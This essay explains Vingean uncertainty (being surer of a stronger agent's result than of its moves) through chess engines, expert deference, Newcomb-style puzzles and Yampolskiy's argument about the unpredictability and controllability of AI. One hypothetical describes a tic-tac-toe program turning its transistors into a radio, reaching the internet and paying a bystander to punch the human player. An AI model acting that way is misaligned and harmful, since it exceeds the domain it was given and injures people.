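# Vingean uncertainty: predicting that a stronger agent will succeed without predicting what it will do

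## The claim that a stronger agent's result is easier to predict than its actions

Vingean uncertainty is being more confident of the result of an agent's actions than of the actions themselves, because the agent is more capable than the person predicting them. For example, a weak chess player facing a strong engine cannot predict its next move but can be nearly certain of losing. Writers on artificial intelligence named it after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who ran into the problem while trying to sell a story.

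In his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge says he planned a sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!" about the first human being with amplified intelligence, but never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell turned it down with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or senile (an option Campbell had not mentioned). He also drew the much larger conclusion that when people create intelligences greater than their own, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. He called that point a singularity. Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, reproduces the passage in *Vinge's Law*.

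Three claims come from this anecdote, and people often confuse them. Vinge's law, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rephrased it, is that fictional characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author can get around this by planting the means of escape several chapters before the hero needs it, choosing only puzzles that the hero can solve, or simply decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. Vinge's principle, which applies outside fiction, is that a less capable agent cannot predict a more capable agent's exact actions in domains too complicated for perfect play. Vingean uncertainty adds that the forecaster's confidence in the result can grow while confidence about the actions shrinks. Yudkowsky described this pattern in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), using the example of a superior opponent in a game.

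The concept named after Vinge is therefore in tension with his own conclusion. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* expressly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than theirs. A person can accept all of Vinge's principle and still expect to predict a good deal.

### Why a weaker player cannot name every move

Deep Blue is the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Suppose a club player could predict its exact move in any position before the clock ran out. The club player could then play those moves against any opponent, and would be at least as strong as Deep Blue. Since the club player is weaker, they cannot predict its moves this way. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided.

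This argument only rules out predicting *every* move. The club player may still foresee a forced recapture, or even most of the moves in a game if the stronger player's advantage depends on a handful of positions. The argument also works only where knowing the action is enough to perform it. Anyone who knows the right chess move can play it, but a spectator who knew exactly how a sprinter would run would still lose the race. So the principle applies to agents that are stronger because they choose better, not because they have more physical strength or money.

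The clause about perfect play also matters, because in tic-tac-toe even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies (Yudkowsky 2015, *Cognitive uncontainability*). Neither side is stronger, so the argument doesn't lead to a contradiction. A forecaster may still have no idea which move the machine will pick when several moves all hold the draw, but that ignorance has nothing to do with capability. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* offers a test for the domains where the principle does apply. A domain is "rich" if more computing power still yields some improvement on the best solution so far. Tic-tac-toe fails the test because a player can explore it completely. A problem with one good solution and nothing nearby to guide the search also fails, and a more capable agent might do no better on it than a person.

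Even complete knowledge of a simple game does not help predict what a program will do if it can act outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player.

The remaining condition concerns the forecaster's resources. A reader commenting on the Arbital page about Vinge's principle asked whether we couldn't predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its computations by hand. On this view, Deep Blue is faster than people but not obviously better, and the principle applies to it only if time is limited.

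The reader seems to be right, but the principle needs only a small change. Deep Blue is a program, so a person could in principle predict its moves by carrying out its instructions one at a time, though not in any feasible amount of time. Anyone who finished could also play those moves, so the ability to predict Deep Blue would still come with the ability to play as well as it does, as the argument requires. Because only computation limits the human, "less capable" has to mean less capable *within a given budget of time and machinery*. Arbital's own wording includes the proviso "without machine aid". Vinge's law needs a similar qualification, since the novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

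The problem would disappear for a forecaster with what philosophers call logical omniscience, the idealised ability to know every logical consequence of what one already knows. If Deep Blue's next move follows from its program and the position on the board, that forecaster would know the move at once from knowing both. Real forecasters have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had the means to compute. For example, someone who knows how to multiply but has not yet multiplied two particular forty-digit numbers is logically uncertain about the product.

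Idealised theories of rational agency tend to assume that this difficulty doesn't arise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that does reasonably well in every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI may be unsure which environment it is in, but it always has the computing power to work out what a candidate environment would do next. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, which means no machine could run it. A chess player facing an engine, by contrast, has less computing power than the engine they want to predict.

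### Yampolskiy's version

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presented the argument as an impossibility proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to pursue its objectives, even if we know its final goals. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He argues that if a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof unchanged.

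The superintelligence version of the argument proves no more than the one about Deep Blue. It replaces the engine with a superintelligence and drops the conditions. It doesn't specify the domain, although a superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe has no better moves available than a careful child has. It also doesn't specify time or machinery, so the pencil-and-paper objection applies again. The phrase "accurately predict decisions" can mean some decisions or all of them, but only the ability to predict all of them would make a person the machine's equal.

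Yampolskiy presents his proof alongside older results. Rice's theorem, from theoretical computer science, states that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's thesis of computational irreducibility is that one cannot predict the behaviour of some complex programs without running them. These limits have a different source from the one in Yampolskiy's proof, because they hold for stupid programs as well as clever ones. Rice's theorem also applies equally to whether a program always wins and to what it does next, so it cannot explain why anyone should find the result easier to predict than the actions.

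Yampolskiy's paper does propose a measure of unpredictability, Bayesian surprise, which is the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing what the agent did. It also offers the rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. The measure is reasonable, but the rule of thumb looks doubtful, because a less capable agent can also be surprising. Yudkowsky notes that an AI might surprise people by searching a region of the possibilities that they handle badly, while being less competent than they are overall. Surprise alone is therefore no evidence that an agent is more capable, so the definition of Vingean uncertainty has to include the words "because the agent is more capable".

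Yampolskiy also concedes that forecasts better than chance remain possible, and that one may learn to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty" without knowing the steps. He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This follows from ignorance of the steps only if safety requires either foreseeing individual actions or being absolutely certain about results. Someone who would settle for high confidence that the results stay within acceptable bounds has no reason to accept either requirement.

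### Forecasting a class of outcomes

A belief that one player is stronger than another can have content even if it doesn't help predict either player's moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrates this by comparing Kasparov with Mr. G, an invented grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky doesn't play chess well enough to tell the two apart. In any given position, he would guess the same next move for both, the one that looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better is a belief that a game between them will probably end in one of the positions that count as wins for Kasparov.

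An outcome class is a large set of final states treated as a single result, such as all the positions in which Kasparov has won. An outcome forecast assigns a probability to an outcome class rather than to a particular action. Such forecasts are vague but not empty. For example, a vast number of possible final positions would refute the forecast that Kasparov will win. Capability is how reliably an agent reaches its goals in a given domain against given obstacles. The definition has to specify both the domain and the obstacles because Kasparov's capability against Mr. G differs from his capability against Deep Blue, and we couldn't infer much from either about how he plays poker.

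Some replies to Vinge's pessimism forecast an outcome without requiring knowledge of the steps that would lead to it. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought that the world after a superintelligence would probably settle into a state close to ideal by the values of whoever built it. That forecast depends on the builders getting their values into the machine. Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Nielsen, who proposed starting by ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid. This requires no knowledge of the machine's goals, but it gives correspondingly little detail about the outcome.

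Not every predictable result comes from an agent's skill. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole, though gravity has no intelligence. Another reader replied, rightly it seems, that someone who knew the chances of the ball going left or right at each point could work out from those alone that it reaches the bottom. Move-by-move probabilities for Kasparov, however, are not enough to forecast his win, as a comparison of Deep Blue with a randomised player makes precise. The forecaster also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

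Yudkowsky proposed a scale for how narrow a target an agent has hit. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, counts those that rank at least as high as the outcome that actually came about, and divides by the total number. Where counting makes no sense, a probability measure over the outcomes takes its place. Optimization power, in bits, is

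$$k = -\log_2(\text{share of outcomes at least as good for the agent})$$

so that 10 bits puts the result in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities. Every additional bit halves the target. The scale also yields outcome classes: "somewhere in the best 1/1,024" picks out a small part of what could happen and leaves open which member of that part it will be.

The formula has known weaknesses. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) treats the share as a probability under a default distribution, which describes what would have happened had the agent not acted. People can disagree about that default. The formula also only ranks outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than the next. A commenter on the same piece raised a problem that matters more for forecasting. If two buttons are equally easy to press, but one brings about the best possible world and the other delivers a taco, the formula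 assigns far more bits to pressing the first. Optimization power describes a result, so a single high score in easy circumstances is little evidence that an agent can overcome obstacles.

Whether the agent is a better-informed expert or a superintelligence, the value of an outcome forecast depends on how well the agent's known goal and capability justify it and how much computation it takes. Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city contains most of the requirements for a confident forecast: the friend must want to get him there, plan well enough to do it, and know the roads. Running a copy of the stronger agent would reveal its actions along with the result, but would take about as much computation as running the agent itself. A forecast based on the agent's goal and track record can take very little computation. Yudkowsky doesn't even need to know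 where in the city the drive begins. But the forecast is only as good as the evidence that the agent has the goal he supposes and that its track record carries over to the case at hand.

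## A better-informed expert whose choice is unknown

A prize lies behind one of ten doors, and a contestant has no idea which. An expert who has seen the prize and wants the contestant to win will choose a door for the contestant. The contestant gives each door a 10% chance of being the expert's choice, and is certain that the choice will win. This is Vingean uncertainty in nearly its simplest form. The expert is more capable at this task because she has seen the prize, not because she reasons better than the contestant.

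Suppose a stranger with no information picks a door at random instead. The contestant again gives each door a 10% chance of being picked, but the chance of winning is now only 10%. For each door, the chance that the prize is there and the stranger picks it is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100, which adds up to 10% across the ten doors.

The expert and the stranger differ in how their choice depends on where the prize is. Each can be described by a table of probabilities, with a row for each door that could hide the prize and a column for each door the chooser could pick. The expert's table has 1/10 in each of the ten cells where the pick matches the prize, and zero elsewhere. The stranger's has 1/100 in each of the hundred cells. Every column in both tables adds up to 1/10, which is the chance that the chooser picks that door. The same is true for a saboteur who knows where the prize is and picks at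 random among the other nine doors, and the saboteur never wins. So a 10% chance for each door is compatible with any chance of success from 0 to 100%.

Because of this link, a contestant who sees the expert walk to door 7 should also conclude that the prize is there, whereas the stranger's choice reveals nothing. A contestant who could predict the expert's choice would already know where the prize was, just as a club player who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play the same moves.

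### Why more knowledge helps on average

The example generalises. Let $U(a)$ be the payoff of an act $a$, and let $K$ be everything the expert knows when she chooses. The forecaster doesn't know what $K$ will turn out to be, but has a probability for each possibility. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the forecaster's expectation, which is an average weighted by those probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid K]$ for the expected payoff of $a$ given what the expert knows. If she picks whichever act has the highest expected payoff given $K$, then

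$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid K]\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The left side is what the forecaster expects the expert to achieve, and the right side is the most the forecaster could expect from choosing alone.

To prove this, take any act $b$ available to the forecaster. Whatever the expert knows, the act she picks has an expected payoff at least as high as $b$'s, because she could have picked $b$. This remains true when we average over everything she might know, and the average of $\mathbb{E}[U(b)\mid K]$ is $\mathbb{E}[U(b)]$. Since $b$ could be any act, the expert does at least as well on average as the forecaster's best act. The two sides are equal only if one act would have been best whatever she had learned.

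If winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, the left side is 1 for the expert who has seen the prize, and the right side is 1/10. An expert who knows only whether the winning door's number is odd or even wins 1/5 of the time. One who knows only the weather outside wins 1/10 of the time, like the contestant.

The guarantee is about averages, so an expert acting on a usually reliable tip will sometimes lose when the contestant's blind guess would have won. It also sets only a minimum, so a contestant who knows just that the expert shares the goal and knows at least as much as they do can infer that the chance of winning is 10% or more. The certainty in the original example comes from knowing *what* the expert knows. The minimum is easy to compute, since the contestant only has to find their own best plan.

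The statistician I. J. Good published the underlying theorem in 1967. He proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to a paper Hosiasson published in 1931. Frank Ramsey also anticipated it in an unpublished note. Good's theorem compares the choices one person would make before and after seeing the evidence. The same proof works if we replace the better-informed later self with another person who has the same goal and would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

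Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, states that the theorem requires the chooser to update by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities they already held conditional on what they have now learned for certain. Graves extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of the prize in poor light. Both results assume that the chooser is logically omniscient, but chess players are not.

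### Demski's Vingean agency

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, bases a notion he calls Vingean agency on this kind of situation. In it, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as effectively as she would with the best plan he can think of. This is the inequality above, with Alice's payoffs in place of the forecaster's. Bob can't predict her actions, so he can only narrow his expectations by working out which outcomes are good or bad for her.

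Most theories of agency ascribe both beliefs and goals to an agent, but Bob has little use for a separate account of Alice's beliefs, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything. His best estimate of her probabilities is his own. In the door example, the contestant thinks there is a 10% chance that the expert is certain of door 7 and a 90% chance that she has ruled it out, which averages to the contestant's own 10%. Bob can still learn from Alice's actions. If she wants cheese and turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left.

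Vingean agency depends on the observer, and it vanishes once Bob can compute what Alice will do. Demski understands how ants find the food in his house, so they have very little Vingean agency for him, but it usually takes less effort to assume that they will find it somehow. He thinks that standard theories of rational choice miss this kind of agency, because they start from a complete list of an agent's choices, including hypothetical ones, and then find beliefs and desires that fit. One reader didn't see why it was a problem for agency to vanish in this way, since people keep the concept of density even though they could, in principle, predict a balloon's ascent by tracking every molecule.

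Another reader objected that Bob may know what Alice believes without being able to use it. Suppose Bob is a mediocre physicist and Alice has just invented general relativity. Bob knows she believes that time and space are relative, but has no idea what this means. He should go on predicting physical events with Newton's physics, even where it contradicts what he knows Alice believes. On this view, Bob needs a separate model of Alice's beliefs for the few topics where he knows something specific about what she believes.

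Demski replied that Bob can accept that time and space are relative without understanding it, and can still predict Alice from his own beliefs. He gave the example of a car mechanic, whom we expect to reach for a wrench because we too believe that repairs often need wrenches, though we couldn't do the repair ourselves. He then raised a harder case, which left him uncertain. If Alice tends to cover a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob can't even divide into equations, Bob has to remember this as a fact about Alice, because it doesn't follow from anything he believes about physics.

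The whiteboard seems to be a counterexample to the claim that Bob can model Alice by her goals alone. It is less of a problem for the forecast that she will get the physics right, because that forecast doesn't depend on what she writes along the way.

A more serious problem for outcome forecasts, raised in a further comment, is that being more intelligent doesn't give Alice all of Bob's evidence. A genius who hasn't looked behind the doors still wins only 10% of the time. Even an arbitrarily intelligent machine would struggle to infer some things Bob knows if it had received no information from outside.

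### What it takes to let an expert decide

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains in terms of decisions when someone should regard another person's opinions as better than their own. On this account, deferring to an expert means being willing to give them power of attorney. More exactly, a person *values* an expert if, for every possible decision, they expect at least as much from letting the expert's probabilities settle it as from any option they could pick themselves. The payoffs are the person's own in both cases, so only the probabilities differ.

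An older principle called Reflection, which philosophers also apply to a person's own later beliefs, requires someone who learns the expert's exact probabilities to adopt them. The expert who has seen the prize satisfies it. Reflection fails for experts who are *modest*, meaning that they aren't certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose a person gives 50% to each of two possibilities, A and B. The expert gives A 90% if A is true, and gives B 80% if B is true. If the person learns that the expert gives A 90%, they can infer that A is true, so they should give A 100% rather than 90%. The person should still let this expert decide, because in a bet that wins 1 for naming the right possibility and loses 1 for naming the wrong one, the expert always wins, whereas the person would break even on average.

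Some philosophers therefore weakened Reflection, so that it requires only adopting the opinions the expert would have after learning which opinions were the expert's. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. One counterexample is an expert who always gives 80% to whichever possibility is false. After learning which opinions were the expert's, this expert would know the truth, so the weakened principle permits deference, even though the expert would always lose the same bet.

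Their own condition, Total Trust, lies between these principles. Write $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the person's estimate of a quantity and $\mathbb{E}_P$ for the expert's. The person totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid \mathbb{E}_P(X) \ge t] \;\ge\; t$$

Someone totally trusts an expert if learning that the expert's estimate is at least $t$ would bring the person's own estimate to at least $t$. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone values an expert if and only if they totally trust the expert.

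The condition has to cover every quantity, because trusting an expert on every yes-or-no question isn't enough. Their counterexample has three possibilities, to which the person gives 17%, 56% and 27%. A gamble pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The person thinks the expert's probabilities could be any of three sets, all of which favour the gamble, so the expert is bound to accept it. But by the person's own probabilities the gamble loses 0.26 on average, so the person should refuse to let this expert decide, despite trusting the expert on every yes-or-no question.

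Dorst and colleagues also show that someone totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when they expect the expert's estimate to be more accurate than their own on every measure in a broad class. Expecting a better score on one popular measure, the Brier score, isn't enough. This limits what a good track record can show, since track records normally use a single scoring rule.

Few experts deserve this much trust. As Dorst and colleagues point out, most people would defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Predicting the outcome requires much less trust. To be confident that the expert will find the prize, the contestant only has to trust her about the doors.

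### Experts with other goals

Bob can expect Alice to do well by her own standards, whatever her goals are, but he can't conclude that she will do well by his. If the expert earns a commission for opening door 4, the contestant can predict which door the expert will open but has only a 10% chance of winning the prize.

Smaller differences in goals can also cancel the benefit of knowing more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she opens it. If Bob decides for her, he first learns one value that the box does not contain. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would open the box unless he had ruled out 8, and she would average about 2.33, which is more than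 2, as the inequality requires. But Bob has a private stake in opening the box, worth either 4 or −3 to him with equal probability. With the stake of 4 he always opens it, and with the stake of −3 he opens it only after ruling out −5. Alice now averages about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

In another case, Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should pay 50 dollars to an expert whose attitude to risk differs from hers, but their arithmetic appears to be wrong. The box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, and Alice would leave it shut. The expert can rule out one value, which makes opening the box worthwhile for her only if that value is −400. This happens a quarter of the time, and opening then brings her about 117 dollars on average. The information is therefore worth at most about 29 dollars to her, even if the expert uses it exactly as she would. Their general point still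 holds, because she should pay such an expert 20 dollars, even though he wants her money and she would rather keep it.

Alice and the expert can disagree much less if the expert is to make *every* decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, given a sufficiently varied range of acts, the expert's preferences must then match Alice's almost perfectly. Whenever Alice would prefer one act to another after learning the expert's beliefs and values, the expert must prefer it too.

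The inequality also assumes that the expert and the forecaster choose from the same options. Herrmann and colleagues describe Alice and Bob, who have identical beliefs and goals. Alice can reach three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if opened. Bob can reach those and two others, worth 2.5 and 5. If each comes across one of their available boxes at random and opens it only when that is worth doing, Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob 1.9. Extra options can't make a well-informed expert with the same goal do worse on a given decision. If Bob's goal differs from Alice's, his extra options may include something worse for her than anything she could have done herself.

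### Experts who misjudge the odds

An expert can know more than the forecaster and still have badly calibrated probabilities, but this often does no harm. An expert who is 99% sure of door 7, when her evidence supports only 60%, picks door 7 either way. *Local Trust* describes a case where it is better to let Alice decide, even though she is overconfident when she gives something a 75% probability. The person delegating has to choose whether to do so before hearing Alice's probability, so they can't correct it first.

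Underconfidence can be harmless in the same way. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives rain 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. Someone who starts at 50% should let this forecaster decide on any bet about rain. But the forecaster will refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, even when it is going to rain. A person who heard the 60% forecast and knew what it meant would accept the bet.

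An expert's miscalibration hurts her when her estimate and the true frequency fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability. Suppose that she gives 95% to events that happen only 60% of the time, and considers a gamble that wins 1 or loses 4, which is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 80%. She accepts it and loses 1 on average, while an ignorant person who always declined would lose nothing. The inequality doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that she maximises expected payoff using probabilities the forecaster would endorse given her evidence. To predict her results, a forecaster therefore needs some idea of her errors as well as her knowledge.

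### When the payoff depends on a forecast of the choice

The proof of the inequality also assumes that the probability of each thing the expert might learn doesn't depend on what she would do with it. Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969, violates this assumption. A predictor offers someone an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more. Yet if the predictor is reliable, people who take only the closed box leave with $1 million, while people who take both leave with $1,000.

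Now suppose the agent is more powerful than the predictor and can simulate it. Decision theorists call this version "agent simulates predictor". She can work out what is in the closed box before she chooses, and taking both boxes then seems obviously better by 1,000 dollars. The predictor can't simulate her, but it may be able to establish by a short argument that she will reason this way. If so, it leaves the closed box empty and she gets only 1,000 dollars. A less powerful agent whom the predictor correctly expected to take only the closed box would have got a million dollars.

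This outcome contradicts the inequality because the averaging over $K$ fails. That step assumes the box is equally likely to be full whether or not the chooser can see inside, but here the predictor fills the box according to how the chooser would use that knowledge.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes the problem precise with two models in which the agent and the predictor search for proofs about each other. One of them searches through proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other searches only up to a fixed length, but in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some action earns her $1,001,000, then for a proof that some action earns her $1,000,000, and then does the same for smaller payoffs in descending order. She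 takes the action in the first proof she finds.

When the predictor has Peano arithmetic and the agent has ZFC, the agent can prove that the predictor will expect her to take one box if and only if she does. She then proves that taking one box brings a million dollars, so she takes one box and gets the money. When they swap, the agent has more computing power and the predictor has the stronger axioms. If the predictor had filled the box, she could confirm this by following its search, prove that taking both boxes brings 1,001,000 dollars, and take both. The predictor can prove that she would do this, so it leaves the box empty and she gets 1,000 dollars.

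A commenter noted that the agent in the losing case doesn't know the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps she is right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent could prove taking one box yields nothing, but not that it yields a million.

A stronger agent can lose out in the same way in a game without boxes. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes Vladimir Slepnev's game between a human and an agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid the number they wrote; otherwise neither is paid. An agent that always makes the best reply to the number it predicts will answer a 9 with a 1. A human who knows this can write 9 and get nine times as much as the agent.

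So a forecaster who knows only that an agent wants money and can out-compute the predictor can't tell whether she will take one box or two. Predicting that she will do well doesn't settle the question, because people disagree about whether doing well means getting the most from the boxes as they stand or being the sort of agent for whom the predictor fills them. The forecaster can't predict her winnings either, which could be $1,000 or $1 million depending on how she makes decisions and how much of that the predictor can work out.

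## A chess engine against a weaker player

In chess, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the rules define what counts as doing well. Both players can also see the whole board, unlike in the game with ten doors, so an engine is stronger only because it can work out more of what follows from the position than its opponent can.

Yudkowsky would guess the same moves for Kasparov as for the lesser grandmaster Mr. G, so his belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only his forecast of the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he divides his probability among a win for Kasparov, a draw, and a win for Mr. G. The stronger he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win. He treats resigning as a move to a lost position, so every game ends in one of these three outcomes. If he gave Kasparov a 70% chance of winning and Mr. G 5%, a match in which each won ten games would be strong evidence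 against his forecast.

### A player that draws its moves from the forecast

Suppose a club player writes down a probability for each of Deep Blue's legal moves before every turn. Arbital describes a second opponent, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random with these probabilities. If the club player thinks there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue will move a certain knight, RandomBlue has a 30% chance of moving it. The club player therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both opponents, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

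Yudkowsky described such a player in 2008, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue, and noted that it would play worse than he does. This is because he always makes the move that looks best to him, while the randomised player makes that move only as often as he expects Kasparov to make it.

For a reasoner without limits, the club player's two expectations would contradict each other. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole game with moves $m_1$ to $m_n$ is

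$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) = P(m_1)\,P(m_2\mid m_1)\cdots P(m_n\mid m_1,\dots,m_{n-1})$$

The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. For the opponent's moves, these probabilities are the club player's forecast, which is the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue. For the club player's own moves, they are also the same if the club player treats both opponents alike. Any particular game is then as likely against Deep Blue as against RandomBlue. The probability of losing is the sum of the probabilities of all the games that the club player loses, so it is the same against both opponents.

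A logically omniscient club player would have done this sum and would expect equal results against Deep Blue and RandomBlue, but both opponents would then be strong. If the player knew Deep Blue's program, they would also know its next move, so their forecast would give that move a probability of 100% and RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue.

A real club player can't add up the probabilities of all possible games, because there are too many. They judge single moves by looking at the board and the likely result from Deep Blue's record. These judgements can be inconsistent because the player never works out what their judgements about moves imply about the result.

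Suppose a game depends on five positions. In each, one move wins and another loses, and the club player can't tell which is which, so the forecast is 50% for each move. RandomBlue picks all five winning moves in one game out of 32 on average. Deep Blue can tell the moves apart, so the club player may be 99% sure that it will find all five. The contestant reasoned in the same way about the expert, who was certain to pick the right door although each door had a 10% chance. But the contestant lacked a fact about the world, while the winning move follows from the position on the board, so an omniscient reasoner would know it.

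One reader thought the randomised player would also be weak because choosing afresh on every turn would make it abandon its plans. Another replied that most chess programs of the time also chose each move without remembering a plan, yet competed with the best players. The quality of the forecast seems to matter more. If Kasparov supplied the probabilities for his own moves, as a third reader proposed, the randomised player would be very strong, and if he had solved chess, it could play perfectly.

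### Updating on a surprising move

The club player should also react differently to the two opponents when one of them makes an unlikely move. Suppose Deep Blue has the option of giving up its queen. This looks like a blunder, but the club player thinks there is a 2% chance that a hidden resource, such as a long forced checkmate, makes it work. Deep Blue will give up the queen if the resource exists and play an ordinary move if it doesn't. The club player expects it to win 95% of the time with the resource and 60% without. Before the move, the forecast of a win for Deep Blue is

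$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.60 = 0.607$$

Deep Blue then gives up its queen. Since it would do this only if the resource exists, the forecast rises to 95%.

RandomBlue gives up its queen 2% of the time whether or not the resource exists, because it only follows the club player's forecast. Its sacrifice is no evidence about the position, so the chance of a hidden resource stays at 2%. To compare this one move fairly, let Deep Blue take over RandomBlue's side for the rest of the game, and suppose that it wins 20% of the time after an unsound sacrifice. The forecast is now

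$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.20 = 0.215$$

The same move, with the same probability beforehand, has led to forecasts of 95% and 21.5%.

Arbital gives a more general argument, which doesn't require the club player to have a particular resource in mind. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. If that isn't the move the club player thought best, either the club player's choice is worse than it looked or Deep Blue's is better. An unlikely move also has to beat all the others, so it is usually much better than it looked. But if the obvious recapture allows checkmate, an unexpected retreat may just be the least bad move left, and the club player's chances have improved.

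The update also depends on how often the engine blunders. If Deep Blue mistakenly gave up its queen in one in a thousand positions without the resource, the forecast after the sacrifice would be 91.5%. If it did so in one in fifty, about half of its sacrifices would be mistakes, and the forecast would fall slightly, from 59.9% to 57.9%. A club player who takes every strange move as a bad sign is assuming that the engine makes this kind of mistake less often than it sees something they have missed.

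One reader pointed out that an opponent who picks legal moves at random is also unpredictable, and that the result is still easy to forecast. The club player becomes more confident of winning as the opponent's moves get more absurd. This isn't Vingean uncertainty, because the unpredictable player is the weaker one.

### Calibration and impossible moves

Yudkowsky assumed that the forecast behind the randomised player is well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 10% chance are played about 10% of the time. He noted that calibration is easy to achieve. If there are 37 legal moves, a forecast that gives each a 1/37 chance will be calibrated, since exactly one of them will be played.

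A reader called this facile and gave the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Someone who always gives heads and tails 50% each is perfectly calibrated, because half of those predictions come true. Someone who gives heads 49.9% and tails 50.1% is badly calibrated, although the two forecasts hardly differ. This is a good reason not to judge forecasters by calibration alone, and Yudkowsky said that a useful forecast must also separate what happens from what doesn't. But the comparison of Deep Blue with RandomBlue works for any forecast, as long as RandomBlue uses the same one.

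Calibration doesn't prevent the randomised player from blundering. Another reader thought it would, because if the player makes dreadful moves by chance, the forecaster must have given those moves too high a probability. But the forecaster can be right about how often Deep Blue makes a kind of move without knowing in which positions it will do so. In a thousand positions like the one with the queen sacrifice, Deep Blue would give up its queen in about 20, so 2% was the right probability, and all 20 sacrifices would be sound. RandomBlue would also give up its queen in about 20, but in positions chosen at random, and on average fewer than one of its sacrifices would be sound.

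A third objection concerned Yudkowsky's example of a dreadful move. He said the randomised player would occasionally open by pushing the pawn in front of its king's knight two squares, which the real Kasparov would never do. Readers replied that if Kasparov would never do it, the forecast should give it zero probability, and then the randomised player would never do it either. They are right about the wording, so "never" has to mean "hardly ever". But small probabilities are still enough to ruin the randomised player's game. If the forecast gives blunders a total probability of 3% on each turn, the chance of at least one blunder in 40 moves is about 70%.

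The club player can't fix this by assigning zero probability to every ugly move, because Deep Blue sometimes plays an ugly move that wins. The club player would have to rule out only the blunders, but isn't good enough to tell them from the brilliant moves.

### Forecasting from two ratings

Chess players have a standard way of forecasting results without looking at moves. It is the rating system that Arpad Elo devised and that FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted in 1970. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score is

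$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. A player who is 400 points ahead has an expected score of 0.909, and one who is 800 points ahead has 0.990. The calculation needs two numbers and no chess, so someone who doesn't know how a knight moves can do it on a pocket calculator.

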